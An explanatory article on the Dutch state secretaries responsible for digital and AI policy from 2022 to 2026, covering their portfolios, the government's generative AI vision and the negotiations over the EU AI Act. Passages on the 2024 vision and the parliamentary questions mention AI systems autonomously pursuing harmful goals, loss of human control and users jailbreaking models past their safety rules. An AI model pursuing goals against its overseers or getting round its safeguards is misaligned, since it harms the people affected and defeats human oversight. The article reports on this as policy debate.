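# Dutch state secretaries for digitalisation and their positions on AI, 2022 to 2026

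## The post, its holders and its powers

Since January 2022 the Dutch government has had a state secretary (*staatssecretaris*), or junior minister, for digital policy, whose brief includes artificial intelligence. Alexandra van Huffelen, Zsolt Szabó and Eddie van Marum held the post in turn at the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (BZK). In February 2026 a new cabinet divided the work between Willemijn Aerdts at the Ministry of Economic Affairs (EZK), who makes most of the AI policy, and Eric van der Burg at BZK, who coordinates the use of AI inside central government.

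The post grew out of complaints that digital policy was too scattered across the ministries. While Mark Rutte was forming his fourth cabinet, the trade magazine Computable reported that critics, many of them in the IT sector, wanted one politician in charge. The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents and disasters, had just recommended a single responsible politician and a single central service for digital security. The coalition only partly met these demands, creating a post for a state secretary rather than a minister and adding relations with the Caribbean parts of the Kingdom to the portfolio.

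### What a state secretary is

A state secretary answers to parliament for part of a ministry's work, under a minister who remains responsible for the whole. The minister draws up the state secretary's list of tasks. Interior minister Pieter Heerma set out Van der Burg's in March 2026 in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Besluit Taakomschrijving Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), whose opening clause requires Van der Burg to stay within the policy the minister has set. State secretaries attend cabinet meetings only when their own subjects come up and have no vote there, which is a weak starting position for someone whose job is to get other ministries to act.

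English texts often call these state secretaries ministers, though the Netherlands has never had a minister for digitalisation in the Dutch sense. Dutch state secretaries may use the title "minister" abroad, where "state secretary" can suggest a civil servant or, to Americans, the head of the foreign service. So the State Secretary for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), a record of the Dutch lower house, became "Minister for Digitalisation" in English. The Government of the Netherlands' German CV, *Eric van der Burg* (2026), likewise uses "Minister" for both Van der Burg's present job and an earlier one on migration, though both are state secretary posts.

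### The holders since 2022

| Holder | Party | Title or portfolio | Ministry | In office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandra van Huffelen | D66 | State Secretary for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation | Interior | 10 January 2022 – 2 July 2024 |
| Zsolt Szabó | PVV | State Secretary for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation | Interior | 2 July 2024 – 3 June 2025 |
| Eddie van Marum | BBB | State Secretary of the Interior, with digitalisation added to an existing portfolio | Interior | June 2025 – 23 February 2026 |
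| Willemijn Aerdts | D66 | State Secretary for Digital Economy and Sovereignty | Economic Affairs | since 23 February 2026 |
| Eric van der Burg | VVD | State Secretary for Kingdom Relations and an Effective Government (*Slagvaardige Overheid*) | Interior | since 23 February 2026 |

None of the changes had anything to do with digital policy. Rutte's fourth cabinet fell over asylum in July 2023, and Van Huffelen, of the social-liberal D66, stayed on as a caretaker for another year. Szabó then joined Dick Schoof's cabinet for Geert Wilders's far-right PVV. He was an unusual choice for the party because he had been a member of parliament for the liberal-conservative VVD, giving up his VVD membership only when the PVV asked him, and came from Capgemini, a large IT supplier to the Dutch state. Szabó left when Wilders pulled the PVV out of the coalition in June 2025, again over asylum. Van Marum,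 of the farmers' party BBB, took on digitalisation in addition to his existing work as a state secretary at the same ministry, where he was responsible for repairing the damage from gas extraction in Groningen. The October 2025 election led to Rob Jetten's cabinet, which split the post.

For roughly twenty of the fifty months before that split, the holder belonged to a caretaker cabinet, which by convention leaves contested decisions to its successor. Van Marum served as digital state secretary only in a caretaker cabinet.

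### Who is responsible for what on AI

*Zsolt Szabó*, a profile on the site of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, lists Szabó's duties. The single line on AI makes him responsible for norms and regulation for digitalisation and technology "in society and government", including AI and algorithms. It also makes him the contact for the algorithm authority, the unit at the Data Protection Authority (AP) that coordinates oversight of algorithms. His other duties gave him much of what he needed to do this work. He coordinated the national digitalisation strategy, represented the country in European and international talks on digital policy, and was politically responsible for Logius and SSC-ICT, two organisations that build and run government IT. Van Marum's list of duties, in the government gazette, the Staatscourant (2025), repeats the AI line almost word for word.

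In 2026 the line moved to Economic Affairs. The Eerste Kamer's *Willemijn Aerdts* lists it among her tasks, with "sovereignty" added to digitalisation and technology. European and international digital policy, the digitalisation strategy, open data and a planned Dutch Digital Service moved with it. The Interior Ministry kept the practical work. The Eerste Kamer's *Eric van der Burg* (2026) has a separate entry for coordinating AI within central government, alongside the government's chief information officer, information security, accessible digital services, Logius and SSC-ICT. Aerdts therefore answers parliamentary questions about the AI Act, while Van der Burg, in principle, answers those about civil servants using chatbots.

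Aerdts described the principle to parliament on 2 March 2026, a week after taking office. She said that she coordinates across the digital economy, society and government, but that for digital government her role is to set the frameworks, while Van der Burg carries out the digital work of central government. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026), the transcript of that budget debate, also records criticism from Barbara Kathmann, a member for the Labour and Green alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. She would have preferred one minister for digital affairs, a "final boss" over all of it. Instead, she said, one state secretary ran exactly what the other was supposed to coordinate, while the justice minister was responsible for cybersecurity and the state secretary at Justice for data protection and the AP. She asked why policy and execution were not put under one person. Aerdts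 replied that civil servants had written advice on the division before either state secretary was sworn in, and that the cabinet intended to publish it.

The two state secretaries gave a more favourable account in a joint letter of 20 April 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, 2026). They wrote that a cabinet had for the first time given one person the coordinating roles for digital economy, government and society. That is true, and it answers part of the old complaint about scattered policy, since before 2026 the digital economy belonged to Economic Affairs and the rest to the Interior Ministry. But the same letter shows that responsibility is now divided in a new way. Aerdts is responsible for the Digital Government Act, the law on secure access to public services online, while Van der Burg is responsible for building the systems that much of the act needs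 to work. When researchers evaluated the act and found the systems unfinished, Aerdts could welcome their verdict on the law but had to refer part of their criticism to Van der Burg's ministry.

The files took longer to divide than the titles. That same month, the cabinet told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag houdende een lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that both ministries had appointed people to work out which dossiers, staff and money belonged where. The budgets would follow only in 2027. When asked whether Aerdts had any money of her own for digital policy, the cabinet pointed to this unfinished work and gave no amount.

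### A coordinator among ministers

The main limit on the post, which predates the split, is that Dutch ministers run their own ministries, so a coordinating state secretary can set a common line but seldom impose a decision. Szabó arrived in 2024 saying that AI policy was too fragmented and that he wanted to centralise it. Gemeente.nu, a news site for local government, called this tough talk from a man who, like Van Huffelen before him, had only coordinating tasks and no control over the other ministries. Corien Prins, chair of the government's scientific advisory council, the WRR, told the site that much would depend on his colleagues, and that everyone except Big Tech would lose if they took coordination to mean keeping one another informed rather than agreeing on a course.

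The law leaves somewhat more room than this suggests. Parliament had wanted to know whether article 44 of the Constitution, the article on ministries and the ministers who head them, gets in a coordinator's way. Aerdts and Van der Burg answered in their April letter that legally it does not. Under an existing decree the coordinator for central government's digital work can:

- set frameworks for the internal operations and information systems of all ministries;
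- assign work for several ministries to one organisation;
- prescribe shared facilities where systems must connect or need protection;
- require ministers to supply information about their systems.

The two still had to work out whether the decree needed changing now that there were two of them. These powers are useful for standards and shared infrastructure but, as described, do not include a veto over a colleague's project.

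A dispute over a VAT system in early 2026 made the difference plain. The tax authority had hired an American company, Fast Enterprises, to build the system that will process about 80 billion euros of VAT a year. Members of parliament asked Aerdts, the new state secretary for sovereignty, what she would do about it. She said that the tender went back to decisions taken years earlier, in a different geopolitical climate, that a hasty exit would bring its own risks, and that the state secretary for Finance would deal with the case in a separate debate. Rik Sanders, in Computable's *Digitale soevereiniteit blijft loze belofte* (2026), took the cabinet's refusal to intervene as a sign that digital sovereignty was an empty promise. That seems hard on Aerdts, who inherited the contract and was not responsible for it, but it is a fair description of her post.

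Cloud computing, which many AI services run on, followed the same pattern. Aerdts told the March debate that she would tighten the conditions for moving government data to the cloud and wanted to include a target for independence from foreign suppliers. But ministries would remain responsible for their own cloud policy and risk analyses. The new policy was out by September. The technologist Bert Hubert (2026), in *Gratis digitale autonomie, zonder digitale dienst*, complained that it consisted purely of recommendations, which would not take effect for four years. Hubert also called the steering of digital autonomy incoherent, with two ministries involved and nobody sure who did what.

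Neither the 2026 budget nor the coalition agreement contained extra money for the digitalisation strategy, which Van Marum had estimated would cost about 950 million euros a year. Kathmann cited that figure to the new cabinet in March. On the day of a committee debate at the end of September, Monterie (2026) reported in *Zonder budget dreigt Nederlandse Digitale Dienst papieren tijger te worden* that the Dutch Digital Service, which is supposed to make the state less dependent on outside IT suppliers, had almost no funding either. Reijner (2026), in *Frustraties in de Commissie Digitale Zaken*, got the impression from that debate that the cabinet was giving both state secretaries very little room. They could not tell parliament which suppliers the government was paying, which made it hard to say which ones it depended on.

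The headline of *Trouw*'s November 2026 interview with Aerdts, as recorded in Drimble's *Staatssecretaris Willemijn Aerdts* (2026), was "I am not responsible for every computer within the government". This is correct as a matter of constitutional law, but it may not satisfy parliament, which has been asking since 2021 for someone who is responsible.

### The benefits scandal

Discrimination by government algorithms became a central concern of Dutch AI policy largely because of the childcare benefits scandal, the *toeslagenaffaire*. For years the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to reclaim a family's entire childcare allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, and many families lost their savings, homes or jobs. From 2013 a self-learning model helped the authority choose whom to investigate.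 The model gave applications a risk score based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and staff examined those with high scores. The AP concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The algorithm was only part of the cause, since the all-or-nothing repayments came from the law as officials and judges applied it. But it showed how a government could sort people by origin without any single official deciding to do so. Rutte's third cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Van Huffelen was the state secretary at Finance responsible for benefits, and for compensating the parents, from January 2020 until she took the digital post. Szabó cited the scandal in 2024 when he promised parliament to act against discriminatory algorithms.

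### The AI Act in outline

The other constant is the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which applies directly in every member state and sets duties according to the risk that a system poses. It bans the riskiest practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, manipulating people into harmful decisions, and reading employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrowly defined cases.

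High-risk systems are the next category below banned ones. They include AI for sensitive uses listed in the act, such as selecting job applicants, grading students, assessing asylum claims and deciding who gets public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. These systems are legal, but the developer has to manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Public bodies generally have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. A model like the one in the benefits scandal would very probably be classed as high-risk today. For many other systems, the act only requires transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.

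The act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because nobody can predict everything they will be used for. Their developers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

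The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office in Brussels. National regulators handle most of the rest, though it took years to settle which Dutch regulators would do this and from when. A Dutch state secretary therefore has little direct control over the most powerful AI systems. Aerdts can argue about the rules for them with the other member states, but she does not enforce those rules.

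## Generative AI and the government's own use of AI, 2023 to 2026

Two members of parliament from D66, Van Huffelen's own party, asked the cabinet for its view of ChatGPT seven weeks after the chatbot's public release. Many of their questions were about schools, where pupils were already using it for homework. Van Huffelen and Micky Adriaansens, the minister of Economic Affairs, replied on 13 March 2023, too late for the committee debate the members had in mind.

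Their answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz en Van Meenen* (2023) were cautious. They thought generative AI could make writing and programming easier, but they shared the members' worries about cheating, biased answers, disinformation and phishing. They pointed out that calculators and computers had also changed teaching and that schools now used them all the time. When asked how ChatGPT would affect the labour market, they first quoted its own output, which said the effect was unknown because the model was still fairly new. They then added in their own words that jobs could disappear and new ones appear.

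The members also asked whether the national AI action plan of 2019 was still good enough. In reply, the two pointed to more recent policy papers and to a committee of civil servants that was following the technology, and promised to consider extra measures where existing ones fell short. The lower house wanted more, and in April 2023 it adopted, by a large majority, a motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz and the VVD member Queeny Rajkowski asking for a single vision on new AI products.

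### The provisional position of December 2023

While that vision was still in preparation, the cabinet gave central government organisations a provisional position on generative AI, in a letter of 11 December 2023. It restated the rules a month later in the Government of the Netherlands' *The government-wide vision on generative AI of the Netherlands*:

- **Any use.** An organisation had to analyse the risks of each separate use before starting. This meant a data protection impact assessment and an assessment of the algorithm, for example with the IAMA, a Dutch method for checking effects on fundamental rights. The chief information officer and the data protection officer then had to advise on the results.
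- **Tools without a government contract**, such as public chatbots. Civil servants, and anyone working for them, could not use these where there was a risk of breaking the law, unless both provider and user could show that they complied. The cabinet's view was that such tools generally could not show this for privacy and copyright law.
- **Tools under contract.** These also had to meet the government's standard terms for IT contracts, or the ministry's own terms where those took precedence.
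- **Open-source tools.** The same risk analysis applied, although the government preferred open source in principle.

A civil servant could not use a public chatbot to summarise a citizen's file unless the ministry and the company behind the chatbot could both show that this was lawful. Pasting in the file would send personal data to a company with which the ministry had no contract. Removing the names would not have been enough, because the cabinet also thought there was a realistic possibility that developers had infringed copyright in making their models, and referred to an opinion by the state's own lawyer. The civil servant could use a contracted tool, but only after two assessments and the advice of two officers.

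The cabinet insisted that it was regulating generative AI rather than banning it. That was a fair description of its policy on contracted tools, but its policy on public chatbots came close to a ban, because a civil servant could hardly prove how a foreign company had trained its model.

### The vision of January 2024

Van Huffelen, Adriaansens and the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Cover letter for the (government-wide) vision on generative AI* (2024), also on behalf of the ministers of the Interior and of Social Affairs. Their cabinet had fallen six months earlier. They had money for the actions already under way, but left the next government to decide on and fund several possible new ones.

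Officials had started work in May 2023. They held sessions with people from health care, public administration, transport and other sectors, and consulted residents with help from the Netherlands AI Coalition, a public-private partnership. A sounding board included the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the trade union federation FNV, the employers' organisation VNO-NCW and the police. The cabinet also asked the Rathenau Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, for a quick study. The institute warned that present and future policy might not be adequate for dealing with generative AI. The cabinet cited this warning in a footnote, but judged that existing policy was largely adequate.

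The vision has four principles. The first is safety, which the cabinet took to mean preventing misuse, accidents and wider disruption. The second is fairness. Developers should respect existing law, regularly test their models for bias and properly pay the people who label their data. The third is that generative AI should serve human welfare and autonomy. Workers should therefore keep control over the content of their work, and some contact with people may be better left to humans. The fourth is that the technology should contribute to sustainability and prosperity. The government promised not to use it where it does great harm to people and the planet.

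Nobody in parliament was likely to vote against these principles. The choices were in the six lines of action:

| Line of action | Examples |
|---|---|
| Collaborate | Public debates, pilots in government services, work on international rules |
| Follow developments closely | A possible AI advisory body, advice from the Social and Economic Council on work |
| Shape and apply laws | Carrying out the AI Act, checking whether privacy and copyright law are still sufficient |
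| Increase knowledge and skills | A guide and training for civil servants, digital literacy in schools |
| Innovate | The Dutch language model GPT-NL, a study of a national test facility, tools for detecting bias |
| Supervise and enforce | Checking that regulators have enough knowledge, staff and money |

Much of this consisted of exploring, encouraging and monitoring. One of the more tangible items was GPT-NL, a model that three non-profit organisations were to build with 13.5 million euros of public money as an alternative to those of American companies.

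The cabinet expected generative AI to reinforce discrimination, use personal data and creative work without permission, and weaken people's skills. It feared dependence on a few American companies. It also expected retraining to lag behind automation, though most economists did not foresee fewer jobs overall. Other risks it named were disinformation, energy use, cyberattacks that run without human intervention, and AI helping people who are trying to make new viruses.

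The Government of the Netherlands had less to offer on very capable future AI. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains, including reasoning, planning and learning. It noted that there was no scientific consensus that AGI existed, that large countries and companies were competing to build it, and that Dutch and other European companies lacked the resources to compete. It took the pace of AI development seriously. According to the figures it cited, the computing power used for training was growing fourfold each year while algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient, a combined tenfold gain.

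The cabinet gave loss of control one sentence, in a passage on accidents. It wrote that AI systems might "more or less autonomously pursue goals in ways that cause harm". It described the underlying alignment problem more clearly in a later passage, explaining that nobody could verify that a model had properly taken on the objectives its makers gave it, and that this would matter more once models acted on their own. Its remedies were mostly international. The Netherlands would argue for audits of advanced models before their release and for rules on publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At home the cabinet would support research into how models work and monitor forecasts of AI progress, but it had no plan for what to do if the forecasts came true.

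### Parliament's objections

Seven parties sent written questions on 16 February 2024. Van Huffelen answered on 27 June, five days before leaving office. By then the EU had adopted the AI Act, and many of her replies in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024) relied on the Act.

GroenLinks-PvdA members said they had read a thorough account of opportunities and risks but found no choice between them. They wanted firm rules on the market before the government embraced the technology. Van Huffelen replied that the AI Act requires systems to be safe before they reach the market, and that government bodies had the IAMA and other instruments for controlling risks. She did not say which opportunities the cabinet would give up.

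The same party asked whether growing dependence on foreign tech giants conflicted with the wish for digital autonomy. Van Huffelen replied that if Dutch organisations stopped buying foreign models, they would miss the newest technology, become less competitive and end up with less autonomy. She wanted to weigh the risks of each dependence while strengthening European companies. Her argument is reasonable, but the 13.5 million euros for GPT-NL was very little money for strengthening those companies.

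GroenLinks-PvdA found the vision vague on AGI and asked whether a strategy was coming. Van Huffelen answered that scientists agreed AGI had not been reached but disagreed on whether and when it would be, and that the cabinet would follow developments. If a model did show signs of AGI, she considered it self-evident that its dangers could count as systemic risks under the AI Act, so the developer would have to identify and reduce them. She thus answered a question about strategy by pointing to the law, which left the developer to act first and, as she explained elsewhere in her replies, the AI Office in Brussels to enforce the rules.

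Members of New Social Contract (NSC), a new centrist party, went further, describing scenarios in which people lose control of AI, with consequences ranging from social disruption to a threat to human existence. They acknowledged that experts disagreed about the likelihood, but noted that a significant number of leading experts took the danger seriously. They wanted an international AI strategy like the Dutch one for cybersecurity, and a list of measures to limit the damage from future advanced AI, since the country could not prevent every incident.

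Van Huffelen replied that the government sought the right balance between opportunities and risks, mainly by carrying out the AI Act. She had not been able to attend the AI safety summit in Seoul but was pleased that some companies had given AI safety institutes access to their models before release. She also mentioned the talks at the United Nations and work on an NSC motion about AI developments that threaten the rule of law. She did not say whether she found the scenarios plausible or take up the proposal for a strategy.

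Three parties asked about the advisory body, which some called a "rapid response team". Parliament had asked for it in October 2023, and the vision had promised to explore it. Eight months later, three ministries were still exploring the idea. NSC asked why, and Van Huffelen referred it to her answer to the VVD, which described the exploration but did not explain the delay. The VVD also wanted to put a question to the new body about a ban on disruptive recommendation algorithms, which parliament had supported but the cabinet had declined to carry out. Van Huffelen thought this might be possible, depending on the form the body took.

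The VVD also asked how the overloaded Dutch grid would handle AI's demand for electricity. She called the concern entirely justified and said that equipment had so far always become more efficient, but acknowledged that nobody could yet predict the effect on demand. In the short term, she said, the country would have to live with the shortage of grid capacity.

D66 wanted more enthusiasm, especially about health care, where its members thought the vision offered support and then withdrew it. Van Huffelen agreed that AI could help with structural problems there and listed guidelines and learning groups that the health ministry was supporting. D66 also asked whether the state's lawyer or the Council of State could clarify whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. She said that only the EU's Court of Justice could settle this. European law has an exception for text and data mining,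 which lets anyone with lawful access copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. She thought this exception probably covered training generative AI.

Members of the Socialist Party (SP) argued that artists would lose twice, because companies took their work and then used it to replace them. They also cited an interview in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell warned of enormous unemployment. Van Huffelen thought Russell's warning needed some nuance. She expected AI to take over parts of jobs rather than whole ones, at least in the short and probably the medium term, and to create new jobs. Artists could reserve their rights, but only for the future, and she admitted that the available ways of keeping work out of training data were not fully effective. When the SP asked whether artists had enough protection, she described unemployment benefit and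 social assistance. She considered a proposed levy on AI companies a matter for the EU.

BBB, the party of Van Huffelen's later successor Van Marum, asked her what percentage of undesirable AI the government could keep out. She had no figure, and acknowledged that users could still talk models out of their safety rules (jailbreaking) and that no watertight defence existed. BBB also asked her to collect the guidelines that civil servants actually used and send them to parliament. She referred to the provisional position, by then six months old, and said that several ministries were developing their own rules. She promised a government-wide guide after the summer, but parliament still did not know how ministries were applying the provisional position.

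The Christian Democrats (CDA) were the mildest, asking how the cabinet would ensure that regulators could cope and whether generative AI made digital literacy more important. Van Huffelen agreed that it did. She answered the question about regulators by pointing to periodic evaluations and talks about dividing the work, and warned that AI expertise was scarce.

### From the provisional to the government-wide position

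At a parliamentary hearing that same June, before taking office, Szabó had announced his plan to centralise AI policy. The vision suggests how hard this would be, since it lists eleven ministries as responsible for carrying out a single law, the AI Act.

The Netherlands Court of Audit published the first broad count of AI in central government in October 2024. Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used, and only 5 per cent of the systems were in the public algorithm register. Many of the systems were not generative AI, so the figures do not measure compliance with the provisional position. But they undercut a reply Van Huffelen had given four months earlier. When GroenLinks-PvdA asked which generative AI the ministries were using, she said, among other things, that the register gave an overview across central government.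 Szabó inherited her agreement with the ministries that they would register at least all high-risk algorithms in 2025.

In April 2025 Szabó replaced the provisional position with one for the whole of government, including municipalities and provinces. In 2023 the cabinet had mainly explained when civil servants could not use generative AI, while the new position gave organisations more room to use it, provided they did so responsibly.

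The new cabinet position changed less than it might seem for civil servants handling personal data. The main obstacle to using public chatbots had been privacy law, which a cabinet position cannot relax, so pasting a file full of personal data into one was still a bad idea. The position helped organisations that wanted to offer their staff a suitable tool. It also gave municipal officials a national policy to follow, whereas the 2023 rules had applied only to central government. Training was no longer just good practice either, because since February 2025 the AI Act had required organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff understand it well enough.

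### AI in the digitalisation strategy

Van Marum sent the digitalisation strategy to parliament in July 2025, a month after taking over the portfolio. AI was one of its six priorities, which also included cloud computing and data. The 2024 vision had treated generative AI as a question for society as a whole, from schools to the labour market, whereas the strategy made AI part of a plan for the government's own digital work. AI depended on the same shared infrastructure and budget as the other priorities.

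Van Marum had to leave the funding to his successors, as Van Huffelen had with the vision, but the strategy never received that budget. In September 2026 Aerdts wrote to parliament that she was lowering the strategy's ambitions because of the lack of money.

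## The European AI Act, 2022 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nine months before Van Huffelen took the digital post. Several Dutch ministries already shared work on it. The lower house sent its questions on the proposal to the state secretary for Economic Affairs, but according to the Tweede Kamer's record, four ministers and the state secretary of the Interior answered them together in October 2021. Economic Affairs led on the act as a law about products and markets, while the Interior Ministry, and so Van Huffelen, dealt with fundamental rights and the government's own algorithms.

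### Van Huffelen and the negotiations

The Netherlands negotiated as one of 27 governments. Their common position of December 2022 would have let the police use live facial recognition in exceptional cases. It did not require organisations to assess the effects of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before using it, and it left the Commission to work out the rules for general-purpose models later. ChatGPT had come out a week earlier, and postponing those rules soon looked like a mistake.

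The European Parliament wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition, a compulsory rights assessment and duties for the makers of large models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models until late 2023. The compromise reached in December 2023 kept narrow exceptions to the ban for the police, limited the rights assessment mainly to public bodies and providers of public services, and gave model developers binding duties. The assessment resembled the IAMA, which the Dutch government already recommended to its own organisations. The Dutch cabinet wanted to go further on the most capable models, and a month later it promised in its vision on generative AI to argue for audits before release. Aerdts later acknowledged that the act sets no point at which it bans AI development.

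Preparations in the Netherlands were divided between ministries in the same way. In December 2023 Van Huffelen wrote to parliament about expanding the AP's algorithm unit. According to the Tweede Kamer, the unit's extra budget was 1 million euros that year and was to double in 2024 and reach 3.6 million in later years. The Tweede Kamer also recorded that Economic Affairs separately gave the unit and the RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, 3.1 million euros in 2024 to prepare for supervising the act.

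Van Huffelen set out her plans for digital supervision, including supervision of AI, in a letter of 24 May 2023. The letter was on the agenda when two committees debated algorithms with her on 17 April 2024, a month after the European Parliament had approved the act. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, the algorithm register held about 340 algorithms, mostly from municipalities. The Dutch parliament had asked her to make registration compulsory, but she had wanted to see the act's final text first. Valize, of the PVV, said that events in Europe were no reason to ignore a request from parliament.

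Six Dijkstra, of NSC, doubted that more rules would help. He pointed to discriminatory fraud detection at the tax authority, the benefits agency UWV, the city of Rotterdam and the student finance agency DUO. In his account, people had often raised the alarm in time, but those in charge had carried on. He preferred a few clear principles, an AP with real power, and a chance for parliament to examine high-impact algorithms before the government used them. This is a serious objection to a law that relies heavily on assessments and documentation, because these achieve little unless someone can stop a system that fails them.

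Stephan van Baarle, of DENK, asked whether the PVV still saw nationality as a good indicator of fraud. Valize, of the PVV, said that ministries should judge this case by case and that the end justifies the means. Eleven weeks later Szabó, also of the PVV, became the next state secretary, but he promised to act against discriminatory algorithms.

### Szabó and the first bans

The act's first bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Three days earlier, Szabó debated emerging technologies with the digital affairs committee. Six Dijkstra saw growing support in parliament for live facial recognition in public places, and did not want a series of new uses to end anonymity in the street. He asked Szabó to guarantee that the act would be enforced against both government and business.

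Members of the Tweede Kamer quickly disagreed about the exceptions. A colleague of the CDA spokesman, Krul, had proposed a motion on disorder at demonstrations. Six Dijkstra asked whether Krul saw a slippery slope, since disorder is much less serious than terrorism or interference by a foreign state. Krul agreed that restraint was necessary, but called facial recognition a powerful tool for a government that seemed helpless against some disturbances. Buijsse, of the VVD, wanted the makers and installers of facial recognition cameras to come from Europe. The act supports Six Dijkstra's distinction, since it does not list ordinary disorder among the permitted uses. The police may use facial recognition to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and find suspects of listed serious crimes, but only if a national law permits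 it.

Krul also raised pornographic deepfakes, which he said made up by far the largest share of deepfakes online. He thought the victims were reasonably well protected on paper but that enforcement was difficult. The act did not yet ban the tools that make them.

The Netherlands had no supervisor for the bans in January 2025, so nobody could have given Six Dijkstra a full guarantee. Szabó and two colleagues had told parliament in November 2024 which existing bodies protect fundamental rights under the act. The government had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2024). The AP and the RDI had just delivered their final advice on how to organise this. RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024) warned that supervisors could take on new tasks only with enough money and staff. Until the government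 appointed supervisors, a victim of a banned system could go to court, and the AP could act under privacy law if the system used personal data.

### Van Marum and the AI omnibus

The August deadline passed two months after Van Marum took over, before the cabinet had made a decision. At the end of September 2025, the caretaker cabinet promised to inform parliament once it had decided.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the AI omnibus, which proposed to delay the high-risk rules, due to take effect in August 2026, because the technical standards were late. These standards translate general duties such as "manage risks" into steps that a developer can follow. Under the proposal, the rules would start some months after the Commission decided that the standards and other support were ready, or on a fixed final date if that took too long.

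Van Marum's cabinet wrote the first Dutch response to the Commission's proposal. It supported less paperwork but objected to changes that went beyond simplification and affected fundamental rights. It accepted a delay but did not want the starting date to depend on a Commission decision. The Jetten cabinet kept this position, and Aerdts took over the negotiations.

The Senate had made the cabinet enter a scrutiny reserve in Brussels, so the cabinet could not commit itself until senators were satisfied with the information they received. Aerdts asked them to lift the reserve on 17 March 2026, four days after the member states had agreed on a common text. In the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een mondeling overleg* (2026), two senators acting as rapporteurs asked who would benefit most from the delay and feared it would be the big American technology companies. Aerdts replied that those companies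 could cope with complicated laws anyway, while small firms and public bodies, which often had no legal department, were struggling to apply rules without standards or guidance.

This is a good argument for the delay. It is weaker as an answer about who benefits, since the delay applies to large companies too, and Aerdts conceded that some of the Commission's other proposals would not reduce the burden on small firms at all. Nor could anyone give the senators a proper estimate, because the Commission had not carried out an impact assessment. The cabinet had asked for one and lost. "The train is moving", Aerdts said, and the Netherlands would have more influence by negotiating on the text than by standing aside. She listed four results:

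- Providers would still have to register high-risk systems.
- The rules on using sensitive personal data now followed the advice of the European privacy regulators.
- The starting date no longer depended on a Commission decision.
- The AI Office would supervise general-purpose AI centrally, while national regulators kept their powers over certain national matters.

The second of these concerned the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias. To find out whether a system discriminates by ethnic origin, a developer may need to know people's ethnic origin, which privacy law normally forbids it to record. The Commission wanted to make it easier to use such data for this purpose. The senators asked whether the government should instead encourage ways to detect bias without it. State secretary Van Bruggen, who is responsible for privacy law, said that the Netherlands had been critical of the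 proposal, but that the member states had adopted most of the regulators' recommendations and limited the exception to cases of strict necessity.

### The written answers of April 2026

The lower house asked more detailed questions, using advice from its temporary committee on fundamental rights. Aerdts, Van Weel and Van Bruggen (2026) answered them on 20 April in *Beantwoording SO-vragen informele Telecomraad*.

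The member states wanted to drop organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, known as AI literacy, and have governments and the Commission encourage it instead. Specific training duties for high-risk systems would remain. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national privacy regulators work together, had advised keeping the duty alongside the encouragement. The three Dutch ministers acknowledged that the member states had not fully followed this advice.

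The high-risk rules exempt systems that reach the market before the starting date, unless the developer later changes them significantly. A later starting date therefore exempts more systems. Members asked why this was necessary. The cabinet called it logical and expected developers to withdraw or substantially change most systems fairly soon anyway. Systems meant for public bodies must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are unchanged. The cabinet is probably right about the speed of change, but the exemption gives companies a reason to keep their changes small.

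The simplified documentation and quality management requirements already available to small and medium-sized firms would extend to "small mid-caps", the next size category up. The cabinet did not want firms to face heavy paperwork as soon as they grew. It expected a very limited effect on citizens' rights, because risk management, data quality and human oversight would remain compulsory. That seems plausible, but it was the cabinet's own estimate, made without an impact assessment.

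Under the member states' text, human rights bodies would have to ask the market supervisors for information about an AI system and could no longer use the act to approach a developer or user directly. Members thought the bodies' powers needed clarifying. The cabinet did not know of any wish to clarify them and noted that the bodies' powers under other laws would not change.

### What the EU adopted

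The European Parliament approved the final omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The member states approved it on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for high-risk systems.

The final rule on AI literacy was stricter than the text Aerdts had described in April. The *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) still requires organisations to take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, although they no longer have to guarantee a sufficient level. The final law also addresses Krul's complaint by banning companies from selling AI systems intended to make intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. The ban also covers general image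 generators if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

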